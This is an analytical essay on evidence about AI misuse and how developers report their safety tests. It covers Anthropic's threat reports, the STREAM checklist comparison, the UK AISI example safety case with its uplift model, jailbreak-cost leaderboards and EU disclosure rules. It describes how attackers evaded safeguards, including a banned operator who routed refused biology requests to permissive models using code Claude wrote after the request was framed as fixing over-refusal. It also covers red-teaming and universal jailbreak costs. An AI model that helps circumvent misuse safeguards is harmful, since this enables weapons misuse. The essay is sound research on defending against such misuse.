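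Anthropic says it designed the classifiers to keep novices from making known weapons. They therefore let through the toxin projects, in which a different class of attacker worked on new compounds that could become medicines or poisons.

The chikungunya case also shows the limits of blocking. The researchers reached Claude through a platform that hid their location. After Anthropic banned the accounts in May, the platform's operator was back within days, and then changed the service so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer had presented the task as a fix for excessive refusals.

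Scientists disagreed about what the cases mean. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, said that many or all of the experiments were basic biology, according to the Greek news article *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*. Researchers often study mutations that already exist in nature, for example to learn how a virus causes disease. Wain-Hobson, in *Anthropic Park 2*, replies that conscientious researchers don't hide their identities and evade safeguards.

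The hiding is weaker evidence than Wain-Hobson suggests. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in these researchers' countries, so even someone doing harmless work there would have to disguise their location to use it. The toxin researcher's instruction to keep the substances vague in progress reports is more suspicious, though it could also be ordinary secrecy. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar whom Wain-Hobson quotes, said it wasn't possible to determine whether the research had any connection to a state weapons programme. He would want to see the researchers' publications, funding and institutional ties, most of which Anthropic withheld.

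There is even less evidence about uplift. Anthropic judges that the bird flu researcher got mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis. Marc Eloit, a retired Institut Pasteur virologist also quoted by Wain-Hobson, said that in every case he had seen, researchers could have managed without AI, although he thought AI put the methods within reach of more people. Anthropic doesn't take the cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat made worse by Claude.

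### How far to trust a company's account

One well-documented case is enough to show that states use commercial AI accounts, and Anthropic has described several. A developer assessing the risk from states should consider its public products as well as the security of its weights. These cases also show how people gain access, such as through resellers and stolen API keys, which a laboratory test of the model would not show.

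But Anthropic chooses the cases, holds most of the evidence and benefits from the conclusions. The reports are also advertisements for its ability to catch attackers. In the November 2025 report, Anthropic encourages security teams to use AI for defence, and in the September report it argues for offering advanced biology only to vetted users. Two days after the September report came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced AI and a ban on using AI to produce biological weapons, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr. Andersen worried that companies like Anthropic could decide for themselves which research was too dangerous and shut it down.

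The facts Anthropic reports can be true even though it has an interest in the conclusions. The most believable parts are those that embarrass the company, such as the invented passwords, the banned operator's return within days and the grant application that Opus 5 wrote. Broad claims that suit Anthropic call for more caution. In the GTG-1002 report, for example, Anthropic says the case probably reflects how attackers use other leading models, but acknowledges that it can see only Claude.

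The number of cases is also weak evidence of how common misuse is. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This count is a better guide than five hand-picked cases, but it can't include institutions that successfully hid their identity. Someone using a stolen API key looks like the key's owner, and some business customers have agreements under which Anthropic doesn't keep their conversations. Adding up different companies' reports wouldn't fix this, and it would count some operations twice, because attackers often use several companies' models.

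Downloaded models are even harder to track. The September report also covers conventional weapons, and The New York Times counted three such cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In one, a researcher whom Anthropic linked to China's Academy of Military Sciences used Claude to build software for attacking air defences, with a default scenario that included targets in Taiwan. The researcher connected the software to another model running on an internal network. Anthropic could learn of that model only because the researcher also used Claude. If state-linked groups switch entirely to models they run themselves, companies will report fewer cases even if the groups are using AI more.

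## How completely model reports state their conditions: the STREAM comparison

Anyone can read a company's model reports and check whether they state the conditions of its safety tests, but outsiders can't check most of what the company says about the attackers it has caught. In October 2025, three researchers compared reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with a checklist called STREAM. Even for the best-documented test they singled out, the developer's description met only 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, some of them only partly.

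No published study appears to count how often developers state the attacker, the access level and the safeguards together, though the STREAM comparison comes closest.

### The checklist

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, published in August 2025, has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests (fixed sets of questions or tasks) of a model's chemical and biological capabilities. Its eight authors, most of them from METR, SecureBio and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard is voluntary, unlike the disclosure duties in European and American law.

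A report gets one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting its stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. Only information in the report itself counts, so a developer that defines its attacker in a separate policy has to repeat the definition. These are the criteria closest to the conditions of a scoped claim:

| Criterion | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The type of actor, the misuse vector (such as a known or a novel pathogen) and the AI capabilities that would help | Which threat model each test relates to, and why the test suits it |
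| Model version | Which versions the testers used, whether any matched the released one, and whether they had full or reduced safeguards | If no tested version matched the release, an estimate of the difference in capability |
| Active safeguards | Which protections were on in each test, and whether testers tried to get around them | How hard they tried, or why they didn't |
| Elicitation | Prompts, sampling, tools and scaffolding | The same in detail, with limits on time or tokens |
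| Human baseline | Who took the test, their scores, and the time and resources they had | How the developer recruited and motivated them, and how certain the scores are |
| Falsification | Which results would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer had registered this in advance |

STREAM illustrates the threat-model criterion with an invented example. A small group with about $15,000, whose members have at most an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, tries to make one of the most tightly regulated pathogens. The imaginary developer assumes that specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for many such people, so it would worry if the model gave them doctorate-level advice that they could follow. It links this threat to a set of test questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, and admits that the questions leave out pathogens that people have used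 as weapons.

This is much more informative than the word "novice", but it omits some of what a reader needs to know about the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's thesis, proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. STREAM's example covers knowledge, group size and money. It doesn't specify how long the group has, what laboratory it can use, or whether any member can get past a model's refusals.

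STREAM also has no criterion for access level. A developer could satisfy all 28 criteria as worded without stating whether its imagined novice uses the public chat product or a downloaded copy of the weights. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* would fill part of this gap. It recommends that developers report whether their safeguards are adequate for each major way they offer a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share their weights, would need separate entries.

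The version and safeguard criteria expose mistakes that a reader could not otherwise see. STREAM recommends testing a model both with and without its safeguards. In one of OpenAI's reports, the protected version surprisingly scored higher than the unprotected one on two chemical and biological tests, perhaps because removing the refusals had damaged the model. In that case, a developer that tested only the unprotected version would have underestimated the capability of the one it released.

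### Scores for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, looked at one report from each of three companies: OpenAI's on o3 (April 2025), Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025). The reports came out before STREAM existed, so none of the companies was trying to meet it.

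For most tests, two of the researchers scored the reporting independently, but only one made the initial assessment of the Gemini report. All three then discussed each score and settled disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising them.

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
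| o3 | ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-documented test | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-documented tests | 5 of 19 | 26% |

(The number of applicable criteria varies because, for example, some apply only to tests that people or models have to grade.)

The study's headline figures look better because, for each criterion, Reed and colleagues took the highest rating that any test in any of the three reports received. By this measure, the developers at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria and fully met 8 of those, while no report met the other 7, even partly. The total is 23 rather than 28, apparently because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for tests with a human baseline and those for tests without one, and merging them leaves 23.

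Each of the 16 criteria was met by at least one developer's report, but no single report met all 16. If three reports each covered a different third of a checklist, their combined score would be 100%, although each report omitted two-thirds of it. The combined figure shows what at least one developer found practical to publish, and Reed and colleagues use it to argue that the companies could easily improve by copying one another.

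For example, all three reports included a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its results, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores, though each company could have given both.

Leaving out the human scores made a large difference to how Gemini's results looked. Google DeepMind compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so a reader could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications. Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests, and on the other three it was plausibly within the margin of error. (On the virology test, the experts had taken a harder version than the model had.)

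The o3 report shows how the choice of outcome can hide a change in capability. OpenAI used a version of the virology troubleshooting test with one correct answer per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which the model has to pick out every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI couldn't have followed the recommendation, because SecureBio published it after the o3 report.

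### Naming the attacker and the safeguards

The totals don't show how well the three developers described their threat models or the safeguards active during testing. Reed and colleagues give the ratings for individual criteria in a chart and a supplementary spreadsheet. Their discussion focuses on three other criteria that no report met: giving an example question, describing elicitation in full, and stating what would have falsified the conclusion.

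In one place, the paper mislabels the example-question criterion as 1.i. That is STREAM's number for the threat model, so a reader who looked it up could wrongly conclude that none of the developers had named an attacker.

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety claims, quotes a central sentence about biology from each company. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats", which gives the type of attacker and the type of weapon. Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages", which gives neither.

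In its joint report on Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern for AI Safety Level 3. A reader has to know what that level covers to identify the attacker. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, explains that the tests for this level examine whether a model can help people with little expertise carry out the main steps of a biological attack.

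None of the three sentences mentions safeguards or access. Each comes from a longer report that may give those details elsewhere, so this comparison covers only the summary claims. But journalists and policymakers are most likely to repeat the summary claims.

### Other evidence on how often conditions are missing

Most other work on the subject criticizes reports or rates their detail rather than counting the individual conditions. Zhang writes that developers and researchers routinely leave their assumptions about attackers implicit, inconsistent or without evidence. STREAM cites Bowen and colleagues (2025) as complaining that some developers publish results only for models with safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be once somebody found a jailbreak. STREAM gives no figure for how common this is.

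In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on the misuse of open models. They concluded that the research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk, and that some of the disagreement arose because researchers had studied different parts of the problem under different assumptions. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions without contradicting each other. The review covers misuse research in general, so it can't show how complete developers' own reports are.

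The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's comparison covers seven companies. It rates Anthropic's reporting on Claude Opus 4 as highly detailed, with more than ten chemical and biological tests, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed. It lists no such tests for DeepSeek R1. Whether a developer reports anything may therefore matter more than the differences between the three reports that Reed and colleagues scored.

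Some 2026 reports specify the attacker's skill. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model from Meta, uses two levels of chemical and biological risk. One covers people with low or moderate skill and medium-impact weapons, and the other covers highly skilled people with high-impact biological weapons. This is a clearer starting point than a single verdict for all attackers, though skill is only one of Zhang's six attributes.

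Separate counts for each condition still wouldn't show how many reports state all three. If 80% of reports named the attacker, 60% named the active safeguards and 50% named the access level, the share naming all three could be anything from zero to 50%, depending on how much those groups of reports overlapped. Someone would have to check each report for all three conditions, and the result would be more useful if they also recorded whether the conditions appeared in the summary or only deep in the document.

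### From a test score to a verdict

Stein-Perlman mainly criticizes developers for not explaining how they get from their results to their conclusions. OpenAI, for example, judged that o3 had not reached its High threshold but didn't explain how this fit with biology scores that mostly matched or beat the expert baseline. Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests without stating what score would have worried it. Anthropic gave thresholds for many individual tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests determined its conclusion.

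The cybersecurity sections had similar gaps. For one set of three simulated networks, Anthropic wrote only that Claude Opus 4 had done "generally" better than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of the three.

Reed and colleagues agree that none of the developers adequately stated what would have changed their conclusions, but they are more sympathetic about the reasons. OpenAI had internal thresholds that it treated as warning signs, and Anthropic had published thresholds for single tests, but readers could not see how several results would combine into a higher or lower risk level. A company that weighs many kinds of evidence may find it hard to write a complete rule in advance. Reed and colleagues therefore suggest that companies publish, and remain free to revise, an indicative set of results that would raise the risk level.

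STREAM gives a hypothetical example with five warning signs, including a gain of at least 30 percentage points for novices and scores above the average expert's on two or more benchmarks. The developer in the example would raise its risk level if at least three of the five appeared, and it shares this rule with the British and American AI institutes before testing. If a real developer did this, outsiders could disagree with the rule itself, not only with the verdict.

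The verdict also depends on elicitation, which can change a score greatly, as Stein-Perlman's examples show. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its test of AI research skills, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow several attempts. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman says he picked these cases because they were bad, so they show how large the problem can be, not how common it is. But none of the reports Reed and colleagues examined described elicitation fully, so a reader can't tell whether a particular low score has the same fault.

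High scores also need an explanation, because they don't prove that a model is dangerous. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that models have rapidly approached perfect scores on most of the publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk. Yet in the Active Site trial, people with access to models of that generation still mostly failed in the lab, so OpenAI may have been right about o3. Stein-Perlman's criticism holds either way, because OpenAI could have had a good reason without giving it to readers.

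### Complete reporting and good testing

Reed and colleagues chose companies that were among the most open about biological testing. Some other companies had published no report on their leading models, or too little to score. Typical reporting in spring 2025 was therefore probably worse than in the three reports.

Reporting may have improved since. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and they wanted others to repeat the exercise on newer models. No comparable scoring of 2026 reports appears to be public. In April 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommended STREAM as a way to make companies' reports comparable, and the follow-up it cited was still the 2025 study.

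A newer report could be more detailed and still fail to meet the STREAM criteria. Anthropic's September 2026 report on Mythos 5.1, for example, contains conflicting statements about which version its experts tested, although identifying the version is one of the simplest criteria to meet.

All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were applying their own standard. They accept that reasonable people could score some items differently. Reviewers from outside the project would be a useful check, especially on criteria where the choice between full and partial credit depends on how much detail counts as enough.

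The comparison covers only benchmarks. STREAM's current version isn't designed for trials with human participants or for expert red-teaming, and by 2026 Anthropic was relying heavily on both in its verdict on Mythos 5. The comparison is also limited to chemical and biological risks. A version for cybersecurity would need at least one more condition, how well the target is defended.

Even a perfect score would show only that a developer had described its tests well. STREAM states that a report can meet the standard even if its tests are badly flawed, and that nobody should use the score to judge whether a model is safe. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a system for summarising published test results, gives a similar warning about its own completeness scores. It uses the term "safetywashing" for the danger that developers might present thorough paperwork as evidence of rigorous testing.

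Good reporting is valuable even when the test is weak, because readers can then see the weakness. In 2024, for example, OpenAI disclosed that the students in its GPT-4 experiment had used a version of the model that could refuse requests.

A low score also doesn't prove that the testing was poor. A developer may have run an excellent test but described it in two sentences, or defined its attacker carefully in a policy that the report doesn't repeat.

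The necessary detail needn't take much space. In its assessment of GPT-5.5, SecureBio reports in two short sentences that "Pre-Release Checkpoint 2" scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, plus or minus 0.3 points, and that the model refused no questions. This gives the version, the result, its uncertainty and the effect of refusals. A reader would still need to know which safeguards were on, because a model may answer every question either when it has no safeguards or when its safeguards don't cover those questions.

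### Whether publishing the conditions helps attackers

Developers have a serious reason to leave some details out of a public report. A detailed account of how testers got around a model's safeguards could serve as instructions, and a list of the steps where the model helps most could direct an attacker to them. STREAM's solution is for developers to show the sensitive details only to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party in the public report. Reed and colleagues gave credit for information withheld for security reasons if the report included such a statement.

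Developers can also publish an example question with the dangerous parts blacked out. STREAM's example removes the name of the pathogen and the laboratory steps but keeps the form of the question and the level of detail a good answer requires. A reader can still judge roughly how hard the test is and what kind of help it measures.

Security is a much better reason for withholding jailbreak methods, exact prompts or the full text of test questions than for leaving out the basic conditions. An attacker learns almost nothing from reading that the developer assumed a novice with a science degree, or that the testers had switched off the model's refusals. Security therefore can't explain why a summary claim doesn't say which attacker the developer assumed.

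If a developer reports its safeguards separately for every platform, as GovAI recommends, it may reveal which platform has the weakest protection. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* says that for some companies it is unclear whether the safeguards against misuse run all the time. Anthropic's biological classifiers, for instance, were absent from its contractors' platforms for almost a year. Publishing that gap while it was open would have shown attackers which platforms to use. But a third party could have known about it and pressed Anthropic to close it.

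Details of a company's internal security raise the same difficulty. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes a separate annex for protections against insiders, because a malicious employee could exploit a description of access rules, monitoring or staff vetting. The main report can still state that those protections exist.

The value of a third party's statement depends on that party's access and independence. METR, for example, could vouch for some of OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss but not for the conclusion, because it never saw the biology thresholds. SecureBio has published some of its own assessments separately from the developers' reports, which makes it harder for a company to choose which findings readers see.

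Reed and colleagues point out that developers may also withhold elicitation methods because the methods are commercially valuable. An outside reviewer can check those details in the same way, but the public report should state which reason applies. Otherwise readers will give a company protecting a trade secret the same benefit of the doubt as one withholding a dangerous method to prevent its spread.

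## The UK AI Security Institute's example safety case for misuse safeguards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. It consists mainly of the reasoning that connects test results to a conclusion, which even detailed model reports often leave out. Google DeepMind, which plans to write safety cases for misuse, distinguishes two kinds in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model could be dangerous and argues that its protections keep the risk low.

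In May 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the non-profit Redwood Research and other groups published *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a worked example of a control case. It describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant would meaningfully help with a large-scale attack if it answered every question. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards on, the assistant adds less than a chosen amount of expected harm.

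The assumed attacker works alone and has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. This person reaches the assistant through the API and has to get past refusal training, classifiers, identity checks and account bans. The developer also pays people to report jailbreaks and retrains its models against newly found ones every 24 hours.

### Measuring safeguards in hours

Clymer and colleagues measure how much the safeguards slow an attacker down. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the stages of an attack. A red team, whose members earn money by breaking the safeguards, then tries to get the assistant to answer these requests. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent.

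The developer tests account bans separately, because constant bans would leave the red team little time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, red-teamers keep their accounts, but the developer adds to their evasion time whenever they would have been banned. A different team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust that figure for illegal methods the team can't try. In a hypothetical example, a red-teamer who works for 40 hours and would have been banned three times, with each ban adding 10 hours, has an evasion time of 70 hours.

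The test also changes the daily retraining schedule, because a red-teamer who found a good jailbreak could use it on the whole list of requests before the next update, while a real novice could use only a few answers a day. During the test, the developer retrains after every three fulfilled requests or after 24 hours, whichever comes first.

Most of the choices are meant to make the safeguards look weaker than they are. Red-teamers have more skill than the average novice and can start with the easiest requests. They own no shares in the company, because a shareholder might not try hard to find a flaw that would delay a release.

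### From hours to harm

An evasion time doesn't show whether attackers would give up. The uplift model answers that question with these inputs:

- a, the number of attempts a year;
- f(t), the distribution of how long attackers persist;
- p_none(t) and p_pre(t), the chance of success after time t without the assistant and with the unprotected assistant;
- Q, the number of requests an attacker makes per unit of time to the unprotected assistant;
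- E(r), the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards;
- D, the expected harm from each success.

Work that involves r requests takes r/Q without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) with them. The chance of success with safeguards, p_post, therefore satisfies:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The uplift is the difference between the risk with the protected assistant and the risk with no assistant:

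U = a × D × ∫ [p_post(t) − p_none(t)] f(t) dt

This is the general uplift formula, averaged over attackers with different amounts of patience and multiplied by the number of attempts and the harm per success. (The paper's printed formula for the risk with no assistant contains p_pre, but its definitions call for p_none.)

The paper leaves its parameter values to an interactive website, so all the figures in this example are invented. There are 100 attempts a year, each success kills 1,000 people, and the developer accepts up to 100 extra expected deaths a year. The safeguards make all work with the assistant take four times as long, so someone who persists for four months gets as far as they would have got in one month without them.

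| Attacker gives up after | Attempts a year | Success with no assistant | Success with unprotected assistant | Success with protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 4 months | 15 | 0.2% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 12 months | 5 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| **Expected successes a year** | | **0.08** | **1.27** | **0.16** |

The unprotected assistant adds 1.19 successes a year, or 1,190 deaths. The protected one adds 0.08 successes, or 80 deaths, which is within the limit.

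### More attackers, or more patient ones

If 5 of the 80 people who give up after a month persisted for a year instead, the uplift would rise from 80 deaths to 130 and the assistant would fail, even though the model and its safeguards had not changed. The safeguards work by exhausting people's patience, so the most patient attackers account for most of the remaining risk. In the original table, they make up 5% of the attackers and produce more than 60% of the uplift. Experts are also likely to know the least about them, because so few people have ever made such an attempt.

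If the assistant attracts more attackers, 113 attempts are enough for the uplift to pass 100 deaths. If the number of attempts would have risen anyway, it has to exceed 125, because the extra attempts also raise the risk that would exist without the assistant.

Clymer and colleagues leave out this second possibility by assuming that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but say a developer can make all of them conservative. This assumption needs particular care because AI may lead more people to try, as in Righetti's model of bioterrorism. In the cyber models of *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the numbers of attackers and attempts, the chance of success and the damage all contributed to the increase in risk. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, which describes the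 same nine cyber scenarios, splits the frequency of attacks into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. This would let a developer distinguish newly attracted attackers from existing ones who try more often.

The formula can also make very strong safeguards look better than they are. If safeguards slowed an attacker's work twelvefold, an attacker who persisted for a year would have a 0.4% chance of success with the assistant, compared with 1% without it. The result would be negative uplift, which could cancel out real uplift to other attackers. In practice the attacker would stop using the assistant, so a careful developer would count the uplift as zero.

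### What would make the argument lapse

Passing the test before release isn't enough, because many more people look for jailbreaks afterwards. The imagined developer keeps its red team working throughout the deployment, and has it search social media and black markets for jailbreaks. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

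Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month is short enough by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a method anyone can use to get unrestricted answers. With their example parameters, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers need time to turn answers into harm. The delay depends on how far below the threshold the risk starts. In the invented example, if the risk rose steadily from 80 deaths a year to 1,190 over twelve months, it would pass 100 in about a week and reach about 170 within a month. The safety case requires the risk to stay below the threshold for the whole month, so the assistant would fail this test even though its current risk is acceptable.

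A developer can withdraw a model quickly, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government banned non-US citizens from using the model on 12 June 2026, three days after its release, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let it search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't separate users by citizenship, so it suspended everyone's access until 1 July, when it had a new system for blocking jailbreaks. But Anthropic acted because of a government order and called the jailbreak "narrow", so the episode doesn't show that a developer would withdraw a popular product because of its own risk estimate.

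Other events would undermine particular parts of the argument:

| The argument relies on | It lapses if |
|---|---|
| The assistant adding serious risk only by helping novices along one route | It also helps experts, or helps novices in another way |
| The tested safeguards being no stronger than the deployed ones | Some users reach the model through a platform with fewer protections |
| Red-teamers being better at evasion than novices | Somebody publishes a jailbreak that novices can copy |
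| Attacks taking long enough for the developer to respond | An attacker can cause the harm within days |
| The safeguards staying in place | Somebody steals or publishes the weights |

The model behind Fable 5 already fails the condition in the first row, since Anthropic says it can significantly help well-resourced attackers when used without safeguards. Anthropic would need a separate argument for those attackers, with different figures for money, skill and patience. The missing classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms are an example of the second row.

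Clymer and colleagues say they have no solution for fast attacks. This makes the method better suited to biological weapons than to many cyberattacks, which an AI agent may complete in only hours.

### Whether the result is falsely precise

E(r) is the only quantity the red team measures directly, and even that measurement includes expert adjustments and extrapolation. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the attackers' patience, the harm from each successful attack and the chance of success without AI. They also use capability tests to estimate the effect of the assistant without safeguards, but no test yet shows how often novices with a current model would complete an attack.

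Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but argue that it is still generally better than no model. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* objected to this general approach, arguing that multiplying many guesses about attackers and attacks may be less informative than asking experts directly for the total damage. The commenter added that the number of attacks might rise sharply if attacks became profitable, or fall as defenders responded.

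The objection is a good reason to distrust the final figure, but a direct estimate of total damage would have to include the same guesses without showing them. With the inputs written out, a critic can dispute the assumption that 5% persist for a year and see how much changing it affects the final figure.

A developer should at least report the uncertainty. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends fitting a probability distribution to each expert's uncertainty about each input, then drawing many random samples to get a distribution for the total risk. In the invented example, suppose the number of attempts, the average rise in the chance of success and the deaths per success each have a 90% range from a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the uplift is about 12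 to 540 deaths.

The average of that distribution is about 156 deaths, even though the middle estimate is 80, because the high values lie much further from the middle than the low ones. The developer's claim is about expected harm, which is the average, so an assistant that passes with a single best guess for each input fails once the developer includes the uncertainty.

Anterola and colleagues applied a similar calculation to biological attacks and concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a numerical limit. A developer could respond by choosing very cautious inputs for the calculation, but Clymer and colleagues warn that excessive caution leads to false alarms and burdens companies unnecessarily.

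### What developers have supplied

By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and that safeguards kept the risk down. Each was therefore relying on the kind of argument that a control case spells out. Zach Stein-Perlman compared their claims in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*:

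| Company | Evidence on misuse through the API | Claim about theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A reasonable outline of its plan and decent evidence of robustness | Protected against most attackers, including organised criminals, but not against some insiders |
| OpenAI | Similar, though less strong | Risks "sufficiently minimized", with no attacker named |
| Google DeepMind | Uses classifiers, but published almost nothing about them | A modest security level, which Stein-Perlman found credible but inadequate |
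| xAI | Unexplained "filters", and a model that answered at most 1% of harmful requests | Protected against motivated non-state attackers, which he found very implausible |

He judged that even Anthropic and OpenAI had not published a full, valid safety case. The comparison covers the strength of the safeguards and the security of the weights, but doesn't include any company's estimate of how many people would try, how long they would persist or how much harm a success would cause. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) still found that no company had demonstrated a credible plan for preventing catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

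Newer evidence mostly concerns how hard it is to evade safeguards. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes red-team tests similar to those in the example. The tests compare answers with an unprotected model's, and participants report how long each jailbreak took to develop. But a jailbreak counts as a high-risk vulnerability only if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions, each at least half as good as the unprotected model's. A jailbreak that got perfect answers to five questions would not count, although in the safety case it would add five fulfilled requests to the attacker's curve.

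FAR.AI, a research non-profit, tested four companies' models under the same conditions and reported the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It estimated how much an attacker using its automated tools would have to spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
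| Grok 4.5 | $58 ($24 for cyberattacks alone) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |

The novice in the safety case has a budget of up to $30,000, which covers even the $14,000. But $14,000 is only a lower limit for the two stronger models, and the true cost could be much higher. On the other hand, FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker and held back some of its attacks, and for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. An attacker can also afford a method that usually fails if each try is cheap. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* recommends dividing the total cost of attempts by the number of successes. A jailbreak that costs $2 to try and works one time in 50 costs $100 per success on average.

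Outsiders would also need data from inside the company to check a claim about safeguards. The data Anterola and colleagues list include how often identity checks accept people they should reject, how often users get past the monitoring, and how often attackers take over accounts.

FAR.AI's results also affect the baseline, because a rival's poorly protected model counts as something attackers already have. Suppose such a model raised the chances in the "no assistant" column of the invented example to 0.4% and 2%, the same as with the protected assistant. The assistant's measured uplift would fall from 80 deaths a year to zero, even though expected successes without it would have doubled. A developer could then pass its own safety case more easily because a competitor had released a model that costs $58 to jailbreak.

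## What European and American law requires developers to disclose

The developer in the example safety case states the attacker, the safeguards and the events that would undermine its argument, but no law requires developers to write such a case. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers give a regulator most of the conditions behind a claim about misuse and publish only a summary. California, New York and Illinois require public reports, but a developer can comply with all three laws without naming the attacker, the access level or the safeguards.

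### The European model report

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that these duties apply to any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice written by independent experts, describes one way to fulfil them. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties apply whether or not a company signs. The drafters expected this to mean about 5 to 15 companies, and gave o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models covered. The reports on these three models had uneven results in the STREAM comparison.

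A company that signs has to write a model report for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. Three measures cover most of what a reader would want to know about a misuse claim:

| Measure | What the report has to contain |
|---|---|
| 7.1 | The versions of the model on offer or in use, and how their safeguards and risks differ |
| 7.2 | A detailed justification for accepting the risk, including safety margins, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold |
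| 7.3 | Assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into products; test results, with elicitation methods and any human baselines; a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and with the model fully elicited |

Under the Code, one model can have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. A report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share their weights, would have to explain how the risks of the two differ. Versions that aren't on sale also count, because the Code's definition of use includes use by the developer. The contractor platforms where Anthropic ran Claude without its biology classifiers would therefore seem to belong in such a report.

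Because Measure 7.3 of the Code calls for a comparison, a developer cannot report only on the product with safeguards. The comparison is of risks rather than scores, but GPT-6 Astra's scores illustrate why it matters. A regulator who saw only the low exploit scores of the public version would badly misjudge what the model can do.

The conditions in Measure 7.2 resemble the list of events after which the example safety case would no longer hold. A developer that relies on its classifiers might list a published jailbreak that gets past them, while one that relies on the Active Site trial might list newer models giving better laboratory advice.

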